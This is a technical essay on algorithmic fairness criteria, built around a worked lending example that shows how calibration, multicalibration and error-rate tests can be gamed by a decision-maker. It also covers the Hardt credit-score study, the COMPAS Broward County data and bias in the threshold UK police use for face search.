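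They tested this on the Adult dataset, which records 48,842 people's characteristics and whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The scores from an ordinary logistic regression were again close to calibrated, by gender as well as race. Leaving out the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, and the scores were also close to calibrated for groups that combined race and gender. More training data reduced departures from sufficiency but not from separation.

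Training can still produce a miscalibrated score if group membership affects the outcome and the model's other inputs do not reveal that membership. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal records. A score that ignores gender therefore tends to overstate women's risk, and some places, including Wisconsin, use gender-specific tools to correct this.

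Requiring calibration can catch failures like this, but a developer who was already trying to predict well usually has to change little to meet the requirement. Liu and colleagues conclude that people should accept calibration as a fairness criterion only where they are comfortable with unconstrained machine learning. Their theorem shows that a low excess loss implies good calibration, but a calibrated score may still predict badly, as does the group-average score, which they call "pathological". An auditor usually cannot catch such a score by measuring its excess loss, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

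### Calibration within many subgroups

Pooling works because the auditor checks group B only as a whole. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every subgroup on a specified list. A rule such as "every combination of four characteristics" can define the subgroups, which may overlap. The researchers' algorithm repeatedly finds errors in these subgroups and corrects the scores. They proved that the corrections need not make the scores less accurate than the original predictions.

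Suppose the lender's files show who has a steady job, and that in group B, only the 500 applicants with original scores of 0.5 or more have one. Of these, 330 (66%) would repay, so a score of 0.42 is badly miscalibrated for them. If the auditor's list includes group B applicants with steady jobs, the lender cannot use the constant score. Partial pooling fails too, because half of the 150 job-holders it moved down to 0.3 would repay.

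The protection extends only to information the lender has. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues judge a score against the best probabilities obtainable from the data available to the algorithm, so a lender can pass without asking about employment, or even while collecting only zip codes. The protection also doesn't cover very small subgroups, because they have too few outcomes to check reliably. And multicalibration constrains only the score, so the lender can still set a higher threshold for group B.

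Companies were slow to adopt the method. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) blame the need to define every subgroup by hand, the amount of computing required and the risk of worse predictions. Their version, which Meta uses in hundreds of models, requires only a list of features. It uses decision trees to search for combinations of features and scores where predictions are wrong, corrects those predictions, and repeats until predictions on separate data stop improving. In live tests, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models.

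These results show that multicalibration is practical at large scale and can improve predictions. They do not show whether it stops a developer who wants to hide something. The developer still chooses the features, and omitting employment could leave the lender's job-holders unprotected.

### The reference-class objection

Every person belongs to many groups, and each group may give a different probability for that person. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with a forecast of whether a woman called Alice will die within a year. One could use the death rate among people like her, but there are many ways to decide who those people are.

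Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses this problem to challenge the common claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people of two races, two ages and both sexes, with equal numbers in each combination. The predicted outcome occurs for 80% of people in every race, every age group and every combination of the two, but for 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman with a score of 8, belongs to groups with rates of 80% (white people, 20-year-olds and white 20-year-olds), 67.5% (women) and 70% (white 20-year-old women). Calibration by race does not determine which of these rates is her probability.

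Hu argues that checking more groups does not remove the difficulty, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. For any other predictor, one can form a group of the people it got wrong. For example, the lender's applicants who scored 0.9 and defaulted are a group with a repayment rate of zero. In her view, multicalibration may make individual predictions more accurate, but it cannot guarantee that equal scores mean the same thing for two people unless it includes the right reference class for each.

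Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that protecting every subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, so they limit the requirement to subgroups that an algorithm could identify from the data. Nobody can tell in advance which applicants with scores of 0.9 will default, so a lender does not discriminate by failing to score the defaulters separately. Emily's sex, by contrast, is known, and an auditor could add it to the list. Hu's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that calibration reveals what a score means for an individual than against the use of multicalibration to check for discarded information.

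The choice of which reference classes to list still matters. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) describes how two models can both match the data on every reference class considered, yet often disagree substantially about individuals. The lender's original score and its constant score of 0.42 both match group B's overall repayment rate, but they differ by 0.48 for an applicant whose original score is 0.9. An auditor who knows which applicants have steady jobs can reject the constant score, while one who knows only their group cannot.

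## Why does separation expose a raised threshold?

Moving a threshold changes which people PPV and FOR cover, but not which people TPR and FPR cover. Group B has 420 members who would repay, however many the lender accepts, so each one it refuses lowers the group's TPR by 1/420.

Let b be the group's base rate and f the density of its scores. If the scores are calibrated and the lender accepts everyone at or above t,

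TPR(t) = ( ∫ₜ¹ s f(s) ds ) / b and FPR(t) = ( ∫ₜ¹ (1 − s) f(s) ds ) / (1 − b).

PPV divides the same numerator as TPR by the share of people accepted, which shrinks as the threshold rises, while TPR divides it by the base rate, which stays put. The derivatives are therefore simple:

dTPR/dt = −t f(t) / b and dFPR/dt = −(1 − t) f(t) / (1 − b).

Raising a group's threshold never increases its true positive rate (TPR) or false positive rate (FPR), and it lowers both unless nobody has a score near the threshold. When the lender moves group B from the common threshold to the exact-parity rule, the group's TPR drops from 0.786 to 0.607 and its FPR from 0.293 to 0.164. Group A's rates stay at 0.879 and 0.452. The table gives group A's rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

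| Rule for group B | TPR gap | FPR gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 9.4 | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Exact parity | 27.2 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 33.2 | 33.2 | −3.8 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 66.5 | 43.5 | −17.1 |

By the time the PPV gap disappears, the TPR gap has almost tripled. If an auditor knew every applicant's true outcome, which is rarely the case, a TPR gap of 27 points would be about ten standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

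Making fewer loans at the same PPV doesn't help the lender either. Canetti and colleagues show that if μ is the share of the group accepted, FPR equals μ(1 − PPV)/(1 − b). TPR equals μ · PPV/b, so both rates are proportional to μ when PPV is fixed. If the lender keeps group B's PPV at 0.729 but makes 35 loans instead of 350, the group's TPR and FPR both fall to a tenth.

TPR also shows the harm from pooled scores, because an auditor calculates it from decisions and outcomes without using the scores. With the partly pooled scores, group B's TPR is 0.607, the same as under the exact-parity rule.

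### The two rules move the threshold in opposite directions

If the lender accepts people from the highest score down and has already set group A's rule, PPV parity allows only one cut-off for group B, with a lottery if necessary. Equal opportunity also allows only one cut-off, but it falls in a different place.

At the common threshold, group B has both the lower PPV and the lower TPR. The lender can raise the group's PPV only by accepting fewer of its members, and can raise its TPR only by accepting more. PPV parity therefore makes the lender stricter with group B, and equal opportunity makes it more lenient.

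To match group A's TPR of 0.879, the lender must accept about 369 of the 420 creditworthy people in group B. Accepting everyone who scores at least 0.5 reaches 330 of them. The lender gets the other 39 by accepting a random 131 of the 200 applicants who score 0.3.

| Rule for group B, with group A's threshold at 0.5 | Accepted from B | TPR, B | FPR, B | Profit from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parity | 350 | 0.607 | 0.164 | 160 |
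| Common threshold | 500 | 0.786 | 0.293 | 160 |
| Equal opportunity | 631 | 0.879 | 0.451 | 108 |

Group B's FPR under the equal-opportunity rule is only 0.1 percentage points below group A's, so the rule also nearly satisfies equalized odds. This near match depends on the lender's particular scores, and equal opportunity does not guarantee it. The rule costs the lender 52 units of profit and lowers group B's PPV to 0.585.

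The opposite movements follow from the monotone likelihood ratio property, the assumption behind Gaebler and Goel's robust test, so they are not specific to this example. When the property holds, the group with the lower base rate never has a higher PPV, TPR or FPR than the other group at a common threshold. Moving from a common threshold to PPV parity can therefore only raise that group's threshold relative to the other group's, while moving to equal opportunity can only lower it.

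### What resistance to manipulation means

Equal opportunity lets the lender refuse creditworthy people only if it refuses the same share of them in each group. To set group B's TPR at 0.607, the lender must also cut group A's to 0.607, which means refusing 228 of the 580 creditworthy people in group A. Under full sufficiency, the same exclusion from group B required only 13 random refusals in group A.

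| Group B's TPR | Test the lender passes | Creditworthy people refused in A | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | Sufficiency | 79 | 474 |
| 0.607 | Equal opportunity | 228 | 447 |
| 0.061 | Sufficiency | 190 | 261 |
| 0.061 | Equal opportunity | 545 | 47 |

The equal-opportunity figures assume that the lender picks the applicants in group A who are most likely to repay. Even under that assumption, a lender that wants almost no borrowers from group B has to give up almost all its business with group A.

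This protects group B because its TPR starts out lower than group A's. The lender could refuse 109 of the 200 group A applicants at 0.5 before the two TPRs met, and a test of equal opportunity would not flag the refusals. Loans to those applicants break even on average, so refusing them would cost the lender nothing.

Equalized odds also limits differences in acceptance rates. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proves that if two groups share a TPR and an FPR,

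μ_A − μ_B = (TPR − FPR) × (base rate of A − base rate of B).

The first factor is below 1 unless the decisions are perfect, so acceptance rates differ by less than base rates. If the example lender gave group B the same error rates that group A has at a threshold of 0.5, their acceptance rates would differ by 0.427 × 16, or about 7 percentage points. Under sufficiency, acceptance rates differ by more than base rates, and the gap in the example was at least 33 points.

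McNamara also covers approximate equality. If each group's TPR and FPR may differ from the overall rates of 0.879 and 0.452 by up to 5% of those rates, the formula allows a gap in acceptance rates of at most 13.5 points. That is still less than the gap in base rates, though a loose tolerance would remove this protection.

### Plotting the rules on a graph

The usual way to compare error rates is a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Each decision rule puts each group at one point on the graph. A perfect rule puts a group in the top left corner, where the lender accepts every repayer and no defaulter. Refusing everyone puts the group in the bottom left corner, accepting everyone puts it in the top right, and accepting at random puts it on the diagonal between them.

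As the threshold falls, a group's point moves from bottom left to top right along a path called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The name comes from signal processing. The example lender's thresholds give these points:

| Threshold | FPR, A | TPR, A | FPR, B | TPR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.071 | 0.466 | 0.017 | 0.214 |
| 0.7 | 0.214 | 0.707 | 0.121 | 0.548 |
| 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.879 | 0.293 | 0.786 |
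| 0.3 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.534 | 0.929 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Straight lines join these points, because a lottery among people with the same score produces every mixture of the two neighbouring rules.

PPV parity has a simple shape on this graph. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, write the common fairness measures as functions of a group's point. For PPV the formula is

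PPV = b · TPR / ( b · TPR + (1 − b) · FPR ).

For a given base rate, PPV depends only on the ratio of TPR to FPR. Rules with the same PPV therefore lie on a straight line through the bottom left corner, where the lender accepts nobody. For a PPV of 0.729, group B's line has a slope of 3.7. The lender can move down that line towards zero loans without changing PPV. Rules with the same FOR lie on a line through the top right corner. Equal opportunity requires the groups' points to be at the same height (the same TPR), and equalized odds requires them to coincide.

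### How to find a rule with equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues used this geometry to turn any existing score into decisions that satisfy equalized odds. Their method uses only a person's score and group, so the lender does not have to retrain its model.

With lotteries, the lender can reach every point between a group's ROC curve and the diagonal. If the curve dips inward, the lender can fill the gap by mixing thresholds. Both groups can share a point only if it lies on or below both curves, so the upper edge of the shared region follows whichever curve is lower at each FPR. The lender then picks the point on that edge with the smallest expected loss.

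The lender needs at most two thresholds to put a group at the chosen point. It accepts everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and accepts people in between at random with a fixed probability. If the group's curve passes through the point, one threshold is enough. Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because the groups' points only need to have the same height, so one threshold per group is enough when scores are continuous.

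If only yes/no decisions are available, the lender can still randomise them, for instance by accepting a fraction of the people it would have refused. Hardt and colleagues find the best such rule by solving a linear program with four unknowns: the probabilities, in each group, of accepting someone who was originally accepted and someone who was originally refused.

The two groups' ROC curves for the example lender cross at an FPR of 0.26 and a TPR of 0.74, which is the lender's most profitable choice under equalized odds. There, it accepts everyone who scores 0.7 or above, plus 38 of the 200 group A applicants who score 0.5 and 162 of the 200 in group B. Its profit is 480 units, the same as under the common threshold, but the number of creditworthy people with loans falls from 510 to 429 in group A and from 330 to 311 in group B.

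A group A applicant with a score of 0.5 now has a 19% chance of a loan, while a group B applicant with the same score has an 81% chance. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects to such lotteries because people in one group cannot get the odds that the rule gives the other. The same objection applies to the lotteries that produced PPV parity and full sufficiency, which favoured group A.

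Allowing a small difference in error rates between groups can make lotteries unnecessary. In one example from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, a tolerance of 0.05 lets each group use a point on its own ROC curve.

Hardt and colleagues prove that setting thresholds after training loses nothing compared with building fairness into the model if the original score is the best possible prediction from the available data, and loses little if the score is close to it. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* tested this on about 11,000 models, most of them trained on US census data to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. The study took the most accurate model for each task, set group-specific thresholds, and compared the result with models trained by other fairness methods. At every level of difference in error rates between groups, the model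 with adjusted thresholds was at least as accurate as the others, within the margin of error. The study did not cover images or text.

### Who pays for poor predictions?

Hardt and colleagues argue that separation gives decision-makers a reason to gather better data. Under equalized odds, the group with the lowest ROC curve limits how well the lender can classify applicants in every group, so better predictions for the other groups bring no benefit until that curve improves. Without such a rule, a lender may find it unprofitable to learn how to assess a small group and refuse most of its members.

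The constant score of 0.42 for group B shows how strongly equalized odds and equal opportunity can discourage the lender from discarding information. Under a common threshold of 0.5, that score let the lender refuse the whole group and lose only the 160 units it had earned there. But a constant score also makes group B's ROC curve the diagonal, so under equalized odds the lender would have to choose at random in group A too, and its total profit would be zero. Under equal opportunity, if the lender left group A's rule unchanged, it would have to accept a random 88% of group B. It would lose 141 units on them, whereas with the original scores it would earn 108.

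Corbett-Davies and Goel dispute the argument about the false positive rate (FPR). They estimated the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County with a model that predicted about equally well for Black and white defendants. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. At a detention threshold of 25%, Black defendants still had a much higher FPR. The gap arose because risk was distributed differently in the two groups, so it was not evidence that the data on Black defendants were worse.

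They then made the predictions for Black defendants worse by pooling low-risk and high-risk people. The FPR fell as the scores moved towards the group's average, and it matched the rate for white defendants once the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. By then, which Black defendants were detained depended mostly on luck rather than risk. A decision-maker can therefore pass a test of FPR alone by predicting risk less accurately.

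Full equalized odds is harder to satisfy this way. With a calibrated score and an AUC of 0.57, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 14 percentage points at any threshold. The difference was probably larger for white defendants, whose scores were far more informative. If so, the TPRs would not have matched. The objection therefore weakens the case for testing FPR alone more than the case for testing both error rates.

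### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues applied their method to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They compared Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people at that score did not default on any account. The researchers therefore imagined a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. For this lender, a loan to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing a non-defaulter. The researchers then found the thresholds that earned the lender the most under each fairness rule.

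| Rule | Share of the highest possible profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal acceptance rates | 69.8% |

Using the same threshold for everyone was almost as profitable for the lender as having no restriction, but Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Requiring equal acceptance rates reversed this disadvantage. Equal opportunity removed it by requiring that people who would not default qualify at the same rate in every group, and it cost the lender less than a quarter as much as equal acceptance rates.

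Equalized odds reduced profit by more than twice as much as equal opportunity did. The scores predicted default best for white people, and a lender that must equalise both error rates cannot use that extra accuracy. Hardt and colleagues found that such a lender also lent more cautiously, so non-defaulters in every group had slightly more trouble getting a loan. The example lender avoided losing profit only because its two curves cross at a point where both groups' marginal applicants break even.

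The profit figures depend on the assumed costs and on the definition of default. For example, a score of 620 corresponded to an 18% risk of default on any account but only about a 2% risk on a new loan. *Classification*, which repeats the exercise with a different cost ratio, warns that such estimates may also be too pessimistic. The published data contain only summary statistics, so nobody can use them to retrain the score with a fairness goal.

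### Why a gap does not prove manipulation

The example lender's common threshold also fails separation, because TPR and FPR suffer from infra-marginality just as PPV does.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a group's FPR rises if its threshold falls or if its base rate increases, so a high FPR could have either cause. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. With a common detention threshold of 25%, Black defendants had the higher FPR. The best way to equalise the rates would be to detain white defendants at a threshold of 17% and Black defendants at 31%. An auditor who demanded equal FPRs would be asking the court to adopt a double standard.

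Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that when an auditor suspects different thresholds, error rates are a poor substitute for the thresholds themselves, which anyone with access to the algorithm can read directly. With the scores, an auditor can also calculate how large the TPR gap would be under a common threshold. For the example lender, it would be 9.4 points. The gap under the exact-parity rule is 27.2 points, so the rule's higher threshold accounts for the other 17.8.

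Neither check works on the partly pooled scores, because the lender does apply a common threshold to them and the auditor's calculation would predict the full gap of 27.2 points.

Error rates also cannot show whether a score relies on an objectionable reason. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, the chance of repayment depends on a person's group, and financial history depends only on whether the person will repay. The most accurate score combines financial history with group membership, which looks like profiling. In the second, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score there is wealth alone, which many people would find easier to defend.

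Both scores violate separation, and the researchers chose the numbers so that groups, outcomes and scores have the same joint distribution in both worlds. No test that uses only those three variables can distinguish the profiling score from the wealth score. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise investigating any violation, but not taking a pass as proof of fairness.

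## How can separation itself be gamed, and what data does it need?

Separation compares error rates across groups. Besides the lender's decisions, the test's result depends on who applies, what counts as a good outcome, how large a gap the auditor tolerates and which groups the auditor compares. A lender that controls any of these four factors can improve its result without treating anyone better.

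### Adding people to the pool

The lender can lower a group's FPR by attracting more applicants who will default and refusing them. Suppose 500 more people from group B apply, all certain to default, and the lender refuses them all. The group still has 170 accepted defaulters, but out of 1,080 defaulters instead of 580, so its FPR falls from 0.293 to 0.157 even though every original applicant gets the same decision.

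Group A has the higher FPR in the example, so a lender that wanted to close the gap would add applicants to that group. At the common threshold, adding 228 hopeless applicants would lower group A's FPR to 0.293. Under the exact-parity rule, which gives group B an FPR of 0.164, hiding the gap would take 740. A careless advertising campaign could attract that many, and refusing them would cost the lender almost nothing.

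TPR is much harder to move this way, because it does not count defaulters. To raise group B's TPR from 0.607 under the exact-parity rule to group A's 0.879, the lender would have to find 947 more people in group B who were certain to repay, and lend to all of them. A lender trying to avoid group B would not want to do this, and it would raise the group's PPV to 0.927, which an auditor would notice.

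When a decision burdens people, assessing a larger pool of them can make a harmful policy look fairer. Suppose the police in Broward County had arrested many more Black residents for minor offences, and all of them had received low COMPAS scores and not reoffended. About 1,640 such arrests would have lowered the FPR for Black defendants from 45% to 23.5%, the rate for white defendants, without removing the higher-risk label from anyone.

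An auditor can guard against this by comparing only people who meet a minimum eligibility standard, or by tracking the mix of scores over time, since hundreds of new applicants with scores near zero would stand out.

### Keeping qualified people from applying

The lender can also raise a group's TPR by shrinking the applicant pool. Under the exact-parity rule, it refuses 165 creditworthy members of group B. If 130 of them never applied, the group's TPR would be 255/290, or 0.879, the same as group A's. The lender would have to discourage the people it was going to refuse, for example by advertising a minimum score, because discouraging creditworthy people at random would leave the TPR about the same.

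In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024) study how a screening rule affects who applies. In their model, a firm screens job candidates with a classifier, and those who pass take a trial that is accurate but costly to them. Candidates do not know whether they will pass the screen, only the PPV that the firm publishes for their group. They pay for the trial only if they pass the screen, and their chance of getting the job then equals the PPV, so they apply if the PPV is at least c, the cost of the trial as a share of the job's value.

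Suppose the example lender's applicants were job candidates with the same scores, and c was 0.7. At a common threshold of 0.5, group A would apply because its PPV of 0.729 is above c, and group B would not because its PPV of 0.660 is below c. Group B would then have no TPR for the auditor to compare. Under the exact-parity rule, group B's PPV would be 0.729 and its members would apply. In this model, a more lenient screen can therefore deter a group from applying, because it sends more candidates into a trial that they will fail.

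Horowitz and colleagues also prove that accuracy only partly limits this power. With a base rate of 0.42 and a cost of 0.7, group B always applies if the classifier is right about at least 82% of its members, and never applies if it is right about fewer than 58%. Between those levels, the firm can produce either result. The common threshold and the exact-parity rule both classify 74% of group B correctly, but the group applies under only one of them.

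As a remedy, they propose an independence condition under which groups apply in order of their base rates, whatever classifier the firm uses. Equalized odds would have this effect, since PPV rises with the base rate when TPR and FPR are fixed. The group with the lowest base rate would still drop out first, so they suggest subsidising its costs. Their experiments used real data but simulated the candidates' choices, and real applicants may have only a vague idea of their group's PPV.

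A decision rule can also change how many people are creditworthy. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, consider people who choose their behaviour knowing how an algorithm will judge it. They point out that equal error rates give everyone the same incentive, whatever their group. At a threshold of 0.5, becoming creditworthy raises a group A member's chance of a loan by 43 percentage points, the difference between the TPR and the FPR. If the lender sets group B's threshold at 0.9, the gain for group B is only 20 points. Fewer members of group B might then try to become creditworthy, and refusing those who gave up would no longer count as an error.

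### Choosing the outcome

Whoever defines the outcome decides which refusals count as mistakes. Suppose the lender counts a loan as a success only if the borrower never pays late, and the chance of this is the square of the person's score, so a score of 0.9 gives a chance of 0.81 and a score of 0.5 gives 0.25. The TPR gaps then shrink, even though the lender's decisions stay the same.

| Rule for group B | TPR gap if any repayment counts | TPR gap if late payers do not count |
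|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 9.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Exact parity | 27.2 points | 18.8 points |

The stricter definition helps the lender because applicants near the threshold rarely meet it, so most of the creditworthy people the lender refused drop out of the calculation.

The outcome may also be easier to record in one group than in another. Data on reoffending usually record new arrests, since nobody knows about every new crime. Suppose the police had arrested another 100 of the 805 Black defendants with false positives in Broward County, for conduct they would have ignored in white defendants. Those 100 people would have counted as true positives. The group's FPR would have fallen from 45% to 42%, so heavier policing would have made the risk score look fairer. PPV would have risen too, so switching to sufficiency does not solve the problem.

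An outcome that records someone's earlier judgement is an even less informative choice. If an employer defines a good applicant as one whom its managers would have rated highly, equal TPRs show only that the new system agrees with the managers' high ratings equally often in each group.

### Moving the threshold for everyone

Error rates from real data are almost never exactly equal, so a usable test needs a tolerance. A lender can exploit this tolerance by moving the threshold for both groups together. The false negative rate (FNR) in this table is 1 − TPR.

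| Common threshold | FPR, A and B | Difference | Ratio | FNR, A and B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.071 and 0.017 | 5.4 points | 4.1 | 0.534 and 0.786 | 25.1 points | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.214 and 0.121 | 9.4 points | 1.8 | 0.293 and 0.452 | 15.9 points | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.452 and 0.293 | 15.9 points | 1.5 | 0.121 and 0.214 | 9.4 points | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.786 and 0.534 | 25.1 points | 1.5 | 0.017 and 0.071 | 5.4 points | 4.1 |

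Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the FPR difference from about 16 points to 5 but increases the FPR ratio from 1.5 to 4.1. If the rule allowed a six-point difference in FPR, the lender would pass at 0.9, even though a defaulter in group A would be about four times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. If the rule covered only TPR, the lender could pass by setting a very low threshold.

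Testing both rates blocks these moves, but a lender can still pass by accepting almost nobody or almost everybody. Suppose the lender accepts a random sixth of the applicants who score 0.9 and nobody else, which gives it about 50 borrowers from group A and 17 from group B. The TPRs are 0.078 and 0.036 and the FPRs are 0.012 and 0.003, so both differences are below five percentage points. Yet creditworthy people in group A are more than twice as likely to get a loan as those in group B. The lender's profit falls from 480 units to about 53, so this approach would mainly suit a lender that did not want to make many loans anyway.

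Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, compare the two ways of stating a tolerance. If two groups have rates M₁ and M₀, the difference measure is |M₁ − M₀|, and the ratio measure is 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger. The two are linked by

ratio measure = difference measure / larger rate.

Because no rate exceeds 1, the ratio measure is never smaller than the difference measure. A limit on the ratio therefore also limits the difference, but a small difference can occur with almost any ratio. If two groups have FPRs of 0.02 and 0.01, the difference is only one percentage point, but one group's rate is twice the other's.

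To see how much this matters in practice, Yeh and colleagues drew 1.5 million random models for each of several prediction tasks, using COMPAS data and a set of political statements labelled as true or false. When the models could not use race or party affiliation, differences in FPR and FNR were usually small, but the ratio measure still ranged from 0 to 1. A developer could therefore meet a limit on differences without trying to make the error rates similar. The researchers also asked five teams that had used the difference measure why they chose it, and all said that earlier papers had used it. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. Their analysis covers only two groups at a time.

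Ratios can also be gamed, because they depend on whether one counts successes or errors. At a threshold of 0.3, the lender's TPRs are 0.983 and 0.929, a ratio of 1.06, while the ratio of its FNRs is 4.1, so a lender that could choose would report the TPRs.

A 2019 bill in Idaho would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it did not pass. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention the bill in a later version of their paper, written with further co-authors.

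### A face-search threshold in the UK

UK police have faced this choice of threshold when searching about 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's, because the software returns only photographs whose similarity score passes a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software by searching photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 others (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). A search for someone in the database is a true positive if it returns that person. A search for someone who is not in the database is a false positive if it returns anyone. The rates below are for the people in the search photographs, and the differences and ratios are calculated from those rates.

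| Threshold | TPR, everyone | FPR, Black people | FPR, white people | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 points | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 points | 9.9 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 points | About 140 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6 points | Undefined |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | None | Undefined |

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference shrinks to a seventh of its size while the ratio grows about thirtyfold. But the ratio of 140 is unreliable because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, so the true ratio could be far lower or higher. Ratios are least precise when rates are close to zero, which is also when differences are most misleading. Publishing the rates with their margins of error avoids both problems.

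At a threshold of 0.90, the false positives disappear, but the false negative rates start to differ by race. The software finds 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, among other conditions. This is a tolerance too, and it depends on how many people are tested, so a developer could pass more easily by testing fewer. At 0.85, the gap between 0.6% and zero was too small to be significant with 401 volunteers.

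In December 2025, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and The Guardian (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*) reported that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained about getting fewer leads. Council documents quoted in the investigation show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

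The Council and the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test puts the TPR at the police setting above 99%, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. It adds that trained staff check every match and that the government has bought a replacement algorithm with no significant differences between groups at some settings. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), relaying coverage in The Guardian, says the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

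The police wanted more leads, and the threshold that produced them also produced most of the disparity. None of this shows that they chose it to pass or fail a fairness test. The disparity also depends on whom the police search for, because a false match harms the person in the database, and most false matches belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches when the National Physical Laboratory gave every group equal weight. When it weighted the searches to match police arrest figures, their share fell to 9% and white men's rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

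### Making the better-served group worse off

A rule that requires equal TPRs does not specify which group's rate should change. Starting from its common threshold, the example lender can comply by making the 131 extra loans to group B, at a cost of 52 units, or by refusing 109 group A applicants at no cost. A lender that cares about profit would choose the refusals. About 54 creditworthy people in group A would then lose their loans without anyone in group B gaining one.

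Philosophers use "levelling down" to mean making groups equal by making one worse off without making the other better off. It can happen with burdens as well as benefits. In Broward County, a court could have equalized the false positive rates of Black and white defendants by giving the higher-risk label to about 318 more white defendants who would not reoffend, without removing it from any Black defendant.

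Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect. In their example of college admissions, following several popular criteria would produce a class that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than the college could otherwise have admitted. One of the criteria would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. They say their criticism also applies when a rule allows small differences between groups.

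Defenders of separation can reply that levelling down is only one way to comply, and that a regulator can rule it out by forbidding any group's TPR to fall. The example lender would then have to make the 131 extra loans to group B. About 92 of those loans would end in default, which would hurt borrowers as well as the lender. A regulator could also set a minimum TPR for every group instead of requiring equal TPRs, but the lender could then keep a gap between groups above the minimum.

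Whether a loss to one group helps anyone else depends on the decision. When a college has a fixed number of places, each refusal frees a place for another applicant. When the lender refuses a loan, it doesn't want to lend the freed money to group B. The higher face-search threshold made the software miss more people who were in the database, but it also spared people in every group from false matches, so it was not pure levelling down.

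### Equal groups with unequal subgroups

Suppose the lender has lowered group A's TPR to 0.786 to match group B's. Half of group B are women, and the men and women have the same scores. The lender now lowers the threshold for group B's men to 0.3. For the women, it accepts everyone at 0.7 or above and only 40 of the 100 who score 0.5. Group B's TPR is still 0.786, but it is 0.929 for the men and 0.643 for the women.

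Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result. Checking men and women separately across the whole population might not reveal it, because the lender could compensate by favouring women in group A.

Large subgroup differences also arose in the face-search test, without any such design. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPR of 5.5% for Black people combined 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Comparing only by sex would also have hidden most of the problem, since the rate for all women was 3.8%. Among Asian people, men had the higher rate, though that difference was not significant.

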